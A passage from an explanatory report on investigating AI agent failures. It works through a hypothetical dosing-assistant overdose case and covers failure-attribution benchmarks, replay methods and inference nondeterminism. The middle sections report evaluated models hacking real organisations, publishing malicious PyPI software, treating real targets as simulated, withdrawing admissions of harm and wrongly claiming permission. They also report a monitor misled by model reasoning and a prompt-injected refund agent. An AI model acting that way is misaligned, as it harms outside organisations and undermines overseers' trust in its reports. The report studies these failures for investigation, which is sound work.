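More data of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but not the bounds. If the faults had injured 600 patients and 150 of the 240 surviving logs showed the wrong unit, the confidence interval would shrink to between 56% and 68%. The bounds would still be 25% (150 out of 600) and 85% (510 out of 600).

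To narrow the bounds, the clinics have to recover the lost logs or learn the same facts in another way. If the laboratory's original messages showed the unit for 18 of the 36 patients, the range would be 30 points wide instead of 60. For example, if 11 of those 18 had the wrong unit, the range would run from 43% to 73%. Recovering this information also tests the confidence interval's assumption that the lost logs resemble the surviving ones. If they do, about 11 of the 18 should show the wrong unit. If only 3 did, the clinics should stop relying on the 62.5%.

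Even just knowing which clinics the lost logs came from could lower the upper bound. Clinic 1 never used the faulty feed, so the feed cannot have put the wrong unit in that clinic's logs. If 10 of the 36 lost logs came from clinic 1, the upper bound would fall from 51 out of 60 (85%) to 41 out of 60 (68%).

The wide range is good enough for some decisions. At least a quarter of the injured patients had a reading in the wrong unit, which is ample reason to correct the feed. The clinics can't yet say that most did, because that would require at least 16 of the 36 lost logs (44%) to contain the wrong unit, compared with 62.5% of the surviving ones. I expect that at least 16 did, unless wrong-unit logs were less likely to be lost than other logs.

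 Anyone who disputes it would need a reason why the wrong unit should be much rarer among the lost logs.

Some of these patients might have received an overdose from the updated model even with a correct reading, so neither range measures the share harmed by the wrong unit.

### How well automated readers find the failing step

A single AI agent can take thousands of steps, so investigators often ask a language model to read the transcript and find where things went wrong. Zhang and colleagues published an early benchmark for this, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, and the task is to name the agent responsible and the decisive step. The best method at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

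Finding the cause is difficult partly because the records are incomplete. Who&When includes what each agent produced but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. Better analysis of the same records would not solve those cases.

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark with fuller records. They ran three agent systems on research and programming tasks, and placed software between the agents and their language models to capture every request, response and tool call. Of 380 runs, 220 failed. Experts labelled the component responsible for each failure and the step that was decisive. The best method using only the records identified the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Re-running the system to test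 suspected causes raised accuracy on the step to 33.3%.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the extra records helped by removing them. "Metadata" here covers the task instructions, the agents' configuration and the system's design.

| Records available to the reader | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

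Removing both the inputs and the metadata cut accuracy by 43% for identifying the step and 18% for identifying the component. Chen and colleagues report these differences as gains of 76% and 22% from adding the records back. Inputs mattered more than metadata for finding the step. If the clinics' log kept each recommended dose but not the kidney reading behind it, it would be missing the more useful of the two.

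Choosing the right step is partly a matter of judgement. When the experts labelled the failures independently, their agreement on the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

The benchmarks also define the decisive step differently. Who&When defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. TraceElephant attributes the failure to a later checker if catching the mistake was that checker's job. In the dosing case, an automated reader using the Who&When definition could identify the wrong unit as the decisive step, while one using TraceElephant's could identify the pharmacist's failed check. Both answers would be correct under their own definitions, so an automated reader's answer should not be used to decide who was responsible.

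Results had improved a lot by October 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a method that first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in the table at step 16, and the system gave the wrong total at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. Across Who&When, its best accuracy was 72.3% for identifying the responsible agent and 52.7% for identifying the step.

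Deng and colleagues also tested the method on 300 text transcripts from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where it found the right step in 80.3% of cases. It named the right agent in 85.4% of the cases where the agent could be scored. But the failures in Pro come from errors that researchers planted, which seem easier to find. When simply given the whole transcript, the same language model found the right step in 69.7% of the Pro cases, compared with 17.9% on Who&When. Real incidents are probably more like those in the older benchmark. Even on Pro, the method named the right type of error in only 41% of cases.

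Transcript length also matters. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Who&When transcripts to current models with simple instructions. The best model on the short transcripts, which average 9 steps, found the right step in 52% of them. The best model on the long transcripts, which average 29 steps, found it in 39%. The 39% is 11 of 28 transcripts, so its confidence interval runs from about 24% to 58%.

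Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models. On the short transcripts, a classifier for one model found the right step in 48% of cases, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. The comparison is not quite fair because the classifiers learned from labelled examples, but it suggests that a model's answer can omit information the model has processed. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses internal activity in a similar way and beats the strongest rival method by 5.65 percentage points on the short transcripts and 9.19 on the long ones.

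An automated reader is therefore useful for choosing which steps a person should read first. It is wrong about half the time on naturally occurring failures, so a person still has to check its choices.

### Anthropic's searches of its own transcripts

A search can also fail because it covers the wrong transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which it thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six runs, which it grouped into three incidents, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models' task was to hack a fictional target and find hidden data. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection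 open.

The first search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes the much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

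This is much better evidence than the first search provided. The wider search also found the incident that the first one missed, although four known cases are a small test of how many incidents it would catch. It could still have missed an incident that left no recognisable sign of internet access.

Anthropic discovered the false police tip on 28 September, according to the Philadelphia police. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further, less serious cases, including some in which models exploited a flaw in a server and got round restrictions on data.

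In a letter of 2 September about the first search, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, tests and dates the 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. A week later Anthropic disclosed a fourth. Casar also asked whether anyone had kept network logs of the test environments. Such logs would be a valuable independent check, because they record a connection regardless of what the model wrote about it.

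Details of known incidents also changed. In one incident, a model published malicious software on PyPI, a public repository for Python software. Anthropic said in July that the software had been available for roughly an hour, then on 9 September that it had been about 90 minutes, and a day later corrected this to less than an hour. It also corrected a statement that another model had broken into several neighbouring systems, when it had broken into only one. A timeline should keep earlier versions so that anyone who relied on them can see what changed.

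### A model's stated reasons as evidence

Anthropic's most important revision was to its explanation of why the models had attacked real systems. In July it judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, and said, based on their reasoning text, that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it accepted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from its statements alone. UK AISI had been more cautious about its own incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

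The PyPI incident shows why the July explanation was too simple. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. It looked for an email address and a phone number to register an account, tried to get money to pay for the number, and eventually published its malicious software, which fifteen outside systems installed. One of those systems leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database. Throughout, its reasoning text generally described the internet as simulated.

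To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised evidence that the systems were real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real after only 1% of its actions.

The researchers also paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to the plan, it answered that they might as much as 88% of the time. By the time it published the software, it almost never gave that answer. When the researchers described the question as a private note that the model's operators would not read, the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers, up from 13%.

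When the model admitted that real harm was possible, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

These results do not prove that the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and tools for interpreting its internal activity gave only weak hints of unstated doubt. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue. That conclusion is less flattering to Anthropic's product than the July one, which is some reason to take it seriously. UK AISI reached a similar view of the separate incident in its own tests. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that UK AISI found the model's reasoning often treated real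 targets as simulated to justify its actions.

A model's stated reasons can mislead automated readers as well as human ones. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when the model's reasoning was removed, but only about 1% when it could read the reasoning, which led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Investigators should therefore have at least one reader, human or automated, judge the actions before seeing the model's explanation.

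Investigators should also ask for an explanation in more than one way. Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company. When asked whether it had permission to attack, it said yes 75% of the time. When the researchers followed up by asking who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model said every time that it had no permission.

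A model's explanation needs two entries in a timeline. If the model wrote "this is a simulation", the first entry is the recorded fact that it wrote this. The second is the inference that it believed the statement or acted because of it, which needs support from something other than the model's own words.

Reasoning text is better evidence of what information a model had taken in. Early in the PyPI run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and would not be acceptable, so it had identified the danger by then, whatever it believed later.

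The clinics should read the dosing assistant's reasoning in the same way. If the assistant wrote that a patient's kidneys were healthy and then recommended a full dose, the text is good evidence that it misread the patient's condition. The text is much weaker evidence that it would have recommended a safe dose if the kidney reading had arrived in the right unit. To test that, the clinics would have to correct the reading and run the assistant again.

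## Testing a suspected cause by re-running the system

To find out whether the wrong unit led to the overdose, the clinics can replay the case, which means running the assistant again from its recorded state. A single re-run would tell them little, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. Instead, they should:

1. define the bad outcome by a fixed rule, such as any dose above the safe limit for this patient's kidneys;
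2. restore the model version, system prompt, settings and full input that the assistant had at the time;
3. run the assistant many times without changing anything;
4. change one thing, in this case the unit of the kidney reading, and run it the same number of times;
5. compare how often the bad outcome occurs in the two sets of runs.

For the patient at clinic 3, the clinics run each version 200 times.

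| Kidney reading | Runs | Overdoses recommended | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded, in the wrong unit | 200 | 118 | 0.59 |
| Corrected to the right unit | 200 | 22 | 0.11 |

The difference is 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval of

0.48 ± 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41/200 + 0.11 × 0.89/200) = 0.48 ± 0.08,

or about 0.40 to 0.56. With only 20 runs of each version and the same rates, the interval would be much wider, from about 0.22 to 0.74.

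The wrong unit therefore made an overdose much more likely. But the assistant recommended a safe dose in 82 of the 200 unchanged runs, so the overdose was partly due to chance. If the clinics skipped the unchanged runs and compared the corrected runs with the real overdose, they would be treating that overdose as certain and would overstate the effect as 0.89 (1 minus the 0.11 overdose rate in the corrected runs).

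The wrong unit can't explain the 22 overdoses in the corrected runs. The model update might, and the clinics can test that by running the old model on both versions of the reading. The 11% overdose rate in the corrected runs isn't directly comparable to clinic 1's rate of 7 per 1,000 recommendations with the updated model and no faulty feed. The replay covers one vulnerable patient and counts what the assistant recommends before any check. Clinic 1's rate is an average over all its patients, many of whom probably have healthy kidneys, and it may leave out overdoses that its pharmacists caught.

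Calculating the probability that this patient would have escaped harm with the right unit requires further assumptions in addition to these two rates.

### Why the unchanged runs matter

AI agents often recover from a failure when they try again. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this in *ReplayRCA* with agents that handled refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. They took 62 failed runs from tasks where the agents failed repeatedly. When they restored a run at a random step and let the agent repeat its own action and continue, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. A useless correction at that step could therefore have appeared to fix the failure.

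To avoid this, Canale and Soulis run the agent five times with its original action and five times with a proposed correction at the same step, then score the correction by how much it raises the success rate. In one case, an AI model proposed changing the amount of a refund. The agent failed all five runs with that change but succeeded in three of five with its original action. The highest-scoring model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 percentage points on average.

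Successful runs can also fail when repeated. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated each of 54 successful runs by teams of agents three times with the same settings. In 39 cases, at least one repeat failed. They also found that a rerun can succeed without correcting the original fault. In one task, the agents had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They could not get the weather records, but in one rerun they correctly guessed 30% from general knowledge.

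Even a correction that reliably prevents an error may not show where the error began. In Canale and Soulis's example, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or entering the right amount at step 40 would prevent the error. Similarly, overwriting the assistant's dose with a safe one would prevent any overdose it recommends, whatever the cause. The clinics learn more by changing the suspected cause itself.

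### Finding the step that mattered

The dosing assistant makes one recommendation from one input, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) is a method for testing them one at a time. It offers five interventions:

| Intervention | Example in the dosing case |
|---|---|
| Re-draw the agent's action, with nothing else changed | Ask the assistant for a dose again |
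| Force a particular action | Make it look up the patient's previous kidney test |
| Replace the result that a tool returned | Supply the kidney reading in the right unit |
| Edit the history the agent sees | Delete an earlier note that the kidneys are healthy |
| Swap the model from that step on | Let the old model choose the dose |

After each intervention, the agent makes all its later decisions afresh. The software repeats this many times and reports the change in the rate of the bad outcome, with a confidence interval.

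Re-drawing actions is the most basic test, but it can make an irrelevant step look important. Shah describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with hidden instructions to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose it makes the wrong decision half the time. If an investigator re-draws the lookup, the agent also has to decide again, so the rate of wrong refunds falls from 100% in the original run to 50%. Re-drawing the decision gives the same 50%, so the lookup seems to matter as much as the decision, although it had nothing to do with the error.

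Shah picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Re-drawing the step that issues the refund changes nothing, because the agent has already decided to issue it. The rule therefore picks the decision, which was the last point at which a different choice could have prevented the refund. With too few runs, though, the confidence interval for the true step may include zero, and the rule would pick an earlier step.

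The last chance to avoid a harm also isn't always the cause that most needs fixing. In the dosing case, re-drawing the assistant's recommendation without correcting the wrong unit lowers the overdose rate from 100% to 59%. Clinics following the rule would therefore select the recommendation, and they might blame the model and overlook the laboratory feed. They would have to replace the reading to find the feed's effect.

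Shah tested the method only on small synthetic systems with known causes. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the method identified it. In another, two steps jointly caused the failure, and testing them separately overstated their combined effect, so the software also includes Shapley values, which split credit between steps. These tests are a sensible start, but they don't show how well the method works on a real agent. It could also require a lot of computation, since re-drawing every step of a 1,000-step run 200 times would take 200,000 partial runs. An automated reader could reduce that number by choosing a few steps to test.

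*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with a corrected version instead of re-drawing it. A language model proposes up to three small corrections to each step, and the software works out what would follow from each correction. A step counts as responsible if any correction turns the failure into a success. Across four sets of tasks, including arithmetic, programming and web research, the corrections repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%).

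This method is good for finding repairs, but it gives weaker evidence of what caused the failure. The score isn't compared with unchanged runs, and each of the three attempts could succeed by chance. If an agent recovered by itself 27.7% of the time, as in the simulated shop, three useless corrections would produce at least one success 62% of the time (1 − 0.723³). On the web research tasks, Bonagiri and colleagues also had a language model predict the outcome instead of running the rest of the task. They checked 30 repairs by hand on each of the two sets of web tasks, and about one in ten of the claimed successes was wrong on one set and one in seven on the other. The model that proposed corrections could also see the right answer, and withholding it lowered the score by 21 percentage points on one set.

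### Why the same input can give different answers

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so the same input should always give the same answer.

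Re-running a model on the same input often doesn't produce the same output, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open model gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature 0 with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

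The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer loses the 0.1 when it rounds the sum. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then change. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

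Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can do the same, though LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. LMSYS's software can also repeat answers exactly at temperatures above 0 by fixing the seed, the starting value for the random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed alone is not enough, because it controls the random choices but not the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that answers can also vary with the type and number of processors, and that more precise 32-bit arithmetic largely solves the problem.

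Customers of a hosted model usually can't control any of this, and may not even be able to set the temperature to 0. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the 21 October 2026 version of its API rejects requests that set a temperature.

The clinics can compare the two rates without getting identical answers, as long as random variation affects both sets of runs equally. They should therefore alternate between the recorded and corrected readings rather than run one set on a busy afternoon and the other overnight. They should also keep the temperature setting the assistant had when the patient was harmed. At temperature 0, the assistant might recommend an overdose almost every time because that was its most likely answer, which would hide the 41% chance of a safe answer.

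The tools and websites that agents use add further variation. Luan and colleagues tried to reproduce 536 failures at temperature 0. Restarting each task from the beginning reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. Feeding the agents their recorded results up to the point of failure, then letting them continue, raised this to 81%. The improvement was largest, at about 26 percentage points, when at least nine recorded steps came before the failure. In one replay, Wikipedia's server rejected a request that it had answered in the original run, which is another reason to save the replies an agent receives from its tools.

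### Checking a replay against the original run

A replay can give the same result every time and still be wrong. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in a simulated environment where an agent's tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script so that any differences had to come from the environment. At each of 24 points, they saved a snapshot, restored five copies of it, and checked that the copies were identical to the original.

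They then let the copies continue and compared them with the live run:

| Comparison | States that differed when 5% of tool calls failed | States that differed when 20% failed |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copies with the live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copies with the live run, after the repair | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that two unrelated series of random tool failures would have differed in about 11 and 20 of the 24 states, so the copies matched the live run little better than unrelated runs would have. But the copies agreed perfectly with one another, and an investigator who compared only the copies would have trusted the replay.

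Computers usually take random numbers in order from a long sequence that the seed determines. The live run had already used part of its sequence before the snapshot, but the snapshot didn't record how much. Each restored copy had the right seed but started at the beginning of the sequence, so its tools failed at different moments from those in the live run. The five copies agreed with each other because they all started from the same wrong position. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position in the sequence as well, every copy matched the live run.

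Checking only the final results would have missed the fault, because the script retried each failed call until it worked and the final grade was the same in every run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change the behaviour of a real language model, and their 24 states come from one environment. They disclose that they added the comparison behind the 9 and 20 after seeing earlier results. These limitations cast little doubt on the main finding, because the cause is clear and repairing it removed every difference.

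Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that investigators publish a "replay certificate" with any replay. It gives the measured rate at which restored copies agree with a separate reference run, which could be the live run or one that the investigators rebuild by repeating the recorded steps. The investigators should set the pass mark in advance and show that their check can detect errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested their own check by making 45 small changes to saved states, and it caught all of them.

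The certificate an investigator needs depends on the claim. Saying what would have happened in one particular run, with the same random draws, requires an exact replay. Comparing rates, as the clinics do, requires only that restored runs produce the same spread of outcomes as live ones, within a margin set beforehand. A hosted model may allow only claims about rates. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to one hosted model with the same seed, none of four comparable answers matched, whereas a model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34.

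The clinics could make such a certificate by re-running ordinary recommendations whose logs survive and comparing the new doses with the recorded ones. They should not use only the injured patients' logs. If investigators select those cases because the assistant recommended an overdose, they are partly selecting for overdoses that happened by chance, so re-runs would show fewer overdoses even if the replay were perfect.

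The certificate is part of a wider reporting standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody should claim an agent failed because of something in its history unless they have changed that thing and run the agent again, or used a method that others have validated through such re-runs. They describe four kinds of change: correcting earlier errors, attributing the same text to a different source, replacing the history with neutral text of the same length, and inserting an error. The attributed source can matter a lot. In one study they cite, models openly corrected the same false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from elsewhere than when it seemed to come from their own reasoning.

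Pakhomov and Nijkamp's second measurement shows how easily a count of past failures can mislead. In a safety benchmark, 84.9% of unsafe actions followed harmful content that had arrived in a reply from an online service, but 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the content that way, so the count alone doesn't show that such replies are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they could not tell whether service replies were more or less dangerous than other routes.

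No one, including Pakhomov and Nijkamp, has yet applied the full standard. A small clinic would find it demanding, but re-running unchanged cases and reporting how well the results match the record seems a reasonable minimum.

### When the model or part of the input is gone

The developer may retire a model before anyone re-runs the case, so a clinic that keeps its logs for six months could still have no model to test. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did so on 30 November, so requests to that model now fail. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, six months after announcing it. It may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and when it shuts down a base model, customers also lose the versions they fine-tuned from it.

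A retired model often still exists. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to let investigators use them. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to pay for continued access after a shutdown. The clinics should ask for access as soon as they suspect a model caused harm, since access is probably easier to get before the model is retired.

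If the vendor refuses, the clinics can use the nearest available model as a stand-in. They should first test it on cases where the retired model's answers survive. If the two models give very different doses, a replay on the stand-in is poor evidence about this patient. A close match wouldn't show that both models handle a wrong unit the same way unless the test cases included some wrong units.

Part of the input may be missing instead. Suppose the log kept the kidney reading but not the patient's weight. If the weight isn't in the medical notes either, the clinics can repeat the comparison at several plausible weights. If the wrong unit greatly raises the overdose rate at every weight, they can attribute the overdoses to the unit error without knowing the true weight. If the effect disappears at some weights, they should report the range of results and say that it depends on the patient's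 weight.

This works less well for a missing document or system prompt, which could have contained almost anything. The clinics can try earlier and later versions, but they can't be sure the real one lies between them.

### Damage outside the agent's history

An agent's mistake can change the agent's environment as well as the text it sees. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file, then fails at a later step. An investigator removes the deletion from the agent's history and reruns the agent from the later step without restoring the file. The file is now missing even though the history shows no deletion. That combination could never have occurred, so the rerun doesn't show what would have happened without the mistake.

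Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that changing only the history measures the effect of what the agent was shown, with the environment left as it was at that point. To measure the mistake's whole effect, investigators have to start the replay before the mistake, or correct both the history and the environment. The difference can be large. In a benchmark they cite, AI agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct version before each one, but only 36.5% when they had to work with the code left by earlier attempts.

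The dosing case could have the same problem. If the laboratory feed also wrote the wrong reading into the patient's medical record, correcting only the assistant's input would leave the error in the record. If the assistant then looked up past results, it would find the wrong reading there, and the replay would understate the harm done by the feed. The clinics should correct the reading everywhere the feed had sent it.

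### What replay cannot test

Re-running the assistant shows the clinics how often it would have recommended an overdose, but they can't re-run the pharmacist's check to learn how often a pharmacist would have stopped it. They could show pharmacists the same recommendation in a mock exercise, but people who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they would on a busy ward.

Other real-world effects are hard to repeat safely. An agent with live access to a hospital's systems might order the drug again during a replay, so investigators need simulated tools. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and don't cover real side effects. Replaying recorded replies is also safer, but the recordings cover only the requests the agent made the first time. If the corrected version makes a new request, the investigator has to invent a reply, and the result then depends partly on that invented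 reply.

Replay also can't isolate the effect of a single training change, because the clinics can't remove one from a finished model. They can only swap the old model for the new one and measure the difference. If the vendor's update combined several changes, only the vendor could separate their effects, probably by training other versions.

The patient's injury lies outside the replay altogether. Doctors have to judge whether a safe dose would have prevented it.

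Finally, a replay requires a record, so for the 36 injured patients whose logs are lost, the clinics have to infer the cause from the pattern of overdoses across all four.

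## Working back from many effects to their sources

Even without the lost logs, investigators know how many overdoses each clinic had and what share of its recommendations involved the update or the faulty feed. Air pollution scientists face a similar problem when they use readings from several monitors to estimate how much of a pollutant came from each chimney. Investigators can use the same methods to estimate how many overdoses each cause added at a clinic, but not to identify which patients it harmed.

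### From emissions to readings

The scientists start with a forward model. The most widely used is the Gaussian plume formula, which predicts the concentration of a pollutant downwind of a single source, such as a chimney:

c = Q / (2πUσ₁σ₂) × exp(−y² / 2σ₁²) × [exp(−(z − H)² / 2σ₂²) + exp(−(z + H)² / 2σ₂²)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- c is the concentration at some point downwind, in grams per cubic metre;
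- Q is the source's emission rate, in grams per second;
- U is the wind speed, in metres per second;
- y is the point's distance to one side of the plume's centre line, and z is its height above the ground, both in metres;
- H is the height of the source, including any further rise of hot gas above the chimney;
- σ₁ and σ₂ are the plume's sideways and vertical spreads, in metres, which grow with distance downwind;
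- exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets.

The formula divides by U because a faster wind spreads the same emission through more air. The first exponential makes the concentration fall away on either side of the centre line in a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, curve. The terms in square brackets do the same for height, with a second term for pollutant that reaches the ground and drifts back up. The formula describes only the average spread. It doesn't model the turbulent motions that smear the pollutant out, according to the University of Manchester's teaching page *Gaussian Plume Model in MATLAB / Python*.

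Suppose a chimney 15 metres high emits 1 gram per second in a wind of 3 metres per second. At 500 metres downwind, the spreads might be 39 metres sideways and 23 vertically. The formula gives about 96 micrograms per cubic metre at ground level on the centre line, but only about 4 at 100 metres to the side, so a monitor in the wrong place could easily miss the plume.

If the chimney emitted twice as much, both concentrations would double. Where two plumes overlap, their concentrations add. So a modeller who knows the wind can calculate what each monitor would record for every gram that each chimney emits, and put the results in a table with a row for each monitor and a column for each chimney. This is an exposure matrix, a table of how strongly each place or group was exposed to each candidate cause. Dispersion modellers sometimes call theirs a source-receptor matrix, as Brännström and Persson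 note in *A measure theoretic approach to linear inverse atmospheric dispersion problems* (2013). The whole forward model then fits in one line:

d = Aq + e

Here d is the list of readings, A is the exposure matrix, q is the list of source strengths, and e is the error in the measurements and the model. The inverse problem is to find q from d.

### Zinc from the smelter at Trail

Studies at a lead and zinc smelter in Trail, British Columbia, show how this works with real data. The earliest, *An inverse Gaussian plume approach for estimating atmospheric pollutant emissions* (Lushi and Stockie, 2009), estimated how much zinc came from four sources on the site that the company could not easily measure directly. Nine open jars collected falling dust for a month at a time, and an instrument recorded the wind every ten minutes. For each ten-minute interval, Lushi and Stockie aligned the plumes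 with the wind and calculated how much zinc would land in each jar, using a version of the plume formula with extra terms for particles that settle and stick to the ground. They then added up the results for the month to get the exposure matrix.

No set of four source strengths is likely to fit all nine readings exactly. Lushi and Stockie therefore used least squares, choosing the strengths that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual readings.

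They also used what they knew about the plant. Two of the sources were identical cooling stacks, so they required equal emissions from both, and they did not allow any source to emit a negative amount. The jars also contained traces of strontium. Of the four sources, only the two cooling stacks emitted it, at about 1 part to 6,000 parts of zinc, so the strontium in a jar was a clue to how much of its zinc came from those stacks.

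For June 2002, Lushi and Stockie estimated total emissions at a yearly rate of 92 tonnes, compared with the 116 tonnes the company reported for that year. But in two of the six months they studied, the calculation put emissions from the site's largest source at exactly zero. They attributed this to one jar, which had collected more zinc than its neighbours even though it stood at right angles to the prevailing wind. After they excluded its data, their combined estimates were about 5% below the company's figure for 2001 and 10% below its figure for 2002.

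Dropping a reading because it leads to an implausible answer is risky, but the jar's position was an independent reason to doubt it. The single-month estimates still ranged from 41 to 131 tonnes a year, although the smelter ran continuously in all six months. The company's figures were also estimates, so the agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove either right.

### Estimating the effects of the update and the feed

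In the dosing case, the clinics correspond to the jars, and the update and the feed to the chimneys. Subtracting the earlier overdose rate of 2 per 1,000 leaves the extra overdoses.

| Clinic | Exposure to the update | Exposure to the feed | Extra overdoses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |

Let u be the number of extra overdoses per 1,000 recommendations that use the updated model, and f the number of extra overdoses per 1,000 that use the faulty feed. Clinic 3's row then gives u + 0.8f ≈ 11. The calculation assumes a typical error of 1 per 1,000 at each clinic, which is about what chance alone would produce. Clinic 2's 90 overdoses, for example, could easily have been 9 or 10 higher or lower, which is roughly 1 per 1,000 of its 10,000 recommendations.

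To apply least squares, the investigators multiply each clinic's row by its exposure to the update and add the rows together. They then do the same with the exposures to the feed. This gives two equations:

2.25u + 1.05f = 19.5

1.05u + 0.93f = 12.7

The solution is u = 4.8 and f = 8.2. The same coefficients give the standard errors, which measure the typical size of the error in each estimate. For the update, the standard error is √(0.93 / (2.25 × 0.93 − 1.05²)), or about 1.0. For the feed, the numerator is 2.25 instead of 0.93, which gives 1.5.

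These estimates predict 4.8, 6.5, 11.4 and 1.6 extra overdoses per 1,000 at the four clinics, all within 0.5 of the actual figures. Across the clinics, 25,000 recommendations came from the updated model and 15,000 used the faulty feed, so each cause accounts for roughly 120 of the 250 extra overdoses.

The errors in the two estimates are correlated at about −0.73. If the update's true effect is larger than 4.8, the feed's is probably smaller than 8.2, because clinics 2 and 3 had both causes and an overdose caused by one can easily be counted toward the other. The sum of the two effects is therefore more certain than how it divides between them. The sum is 13.0 with a standard error of 1.0, which would have been 1.8 if the errors were uncorrelated.

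### Why two clinics are not enough

Suppose only clinics 2 and 3 had reported. The investigators would still get an answer, because two equations are enough to find two unknowns. Doubling clinic 2's row gives u + f = 14, and clinic 3's row is u + 0.8f = 11. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.2f = 3, so the feed's effect is 15 and the update's is −1.

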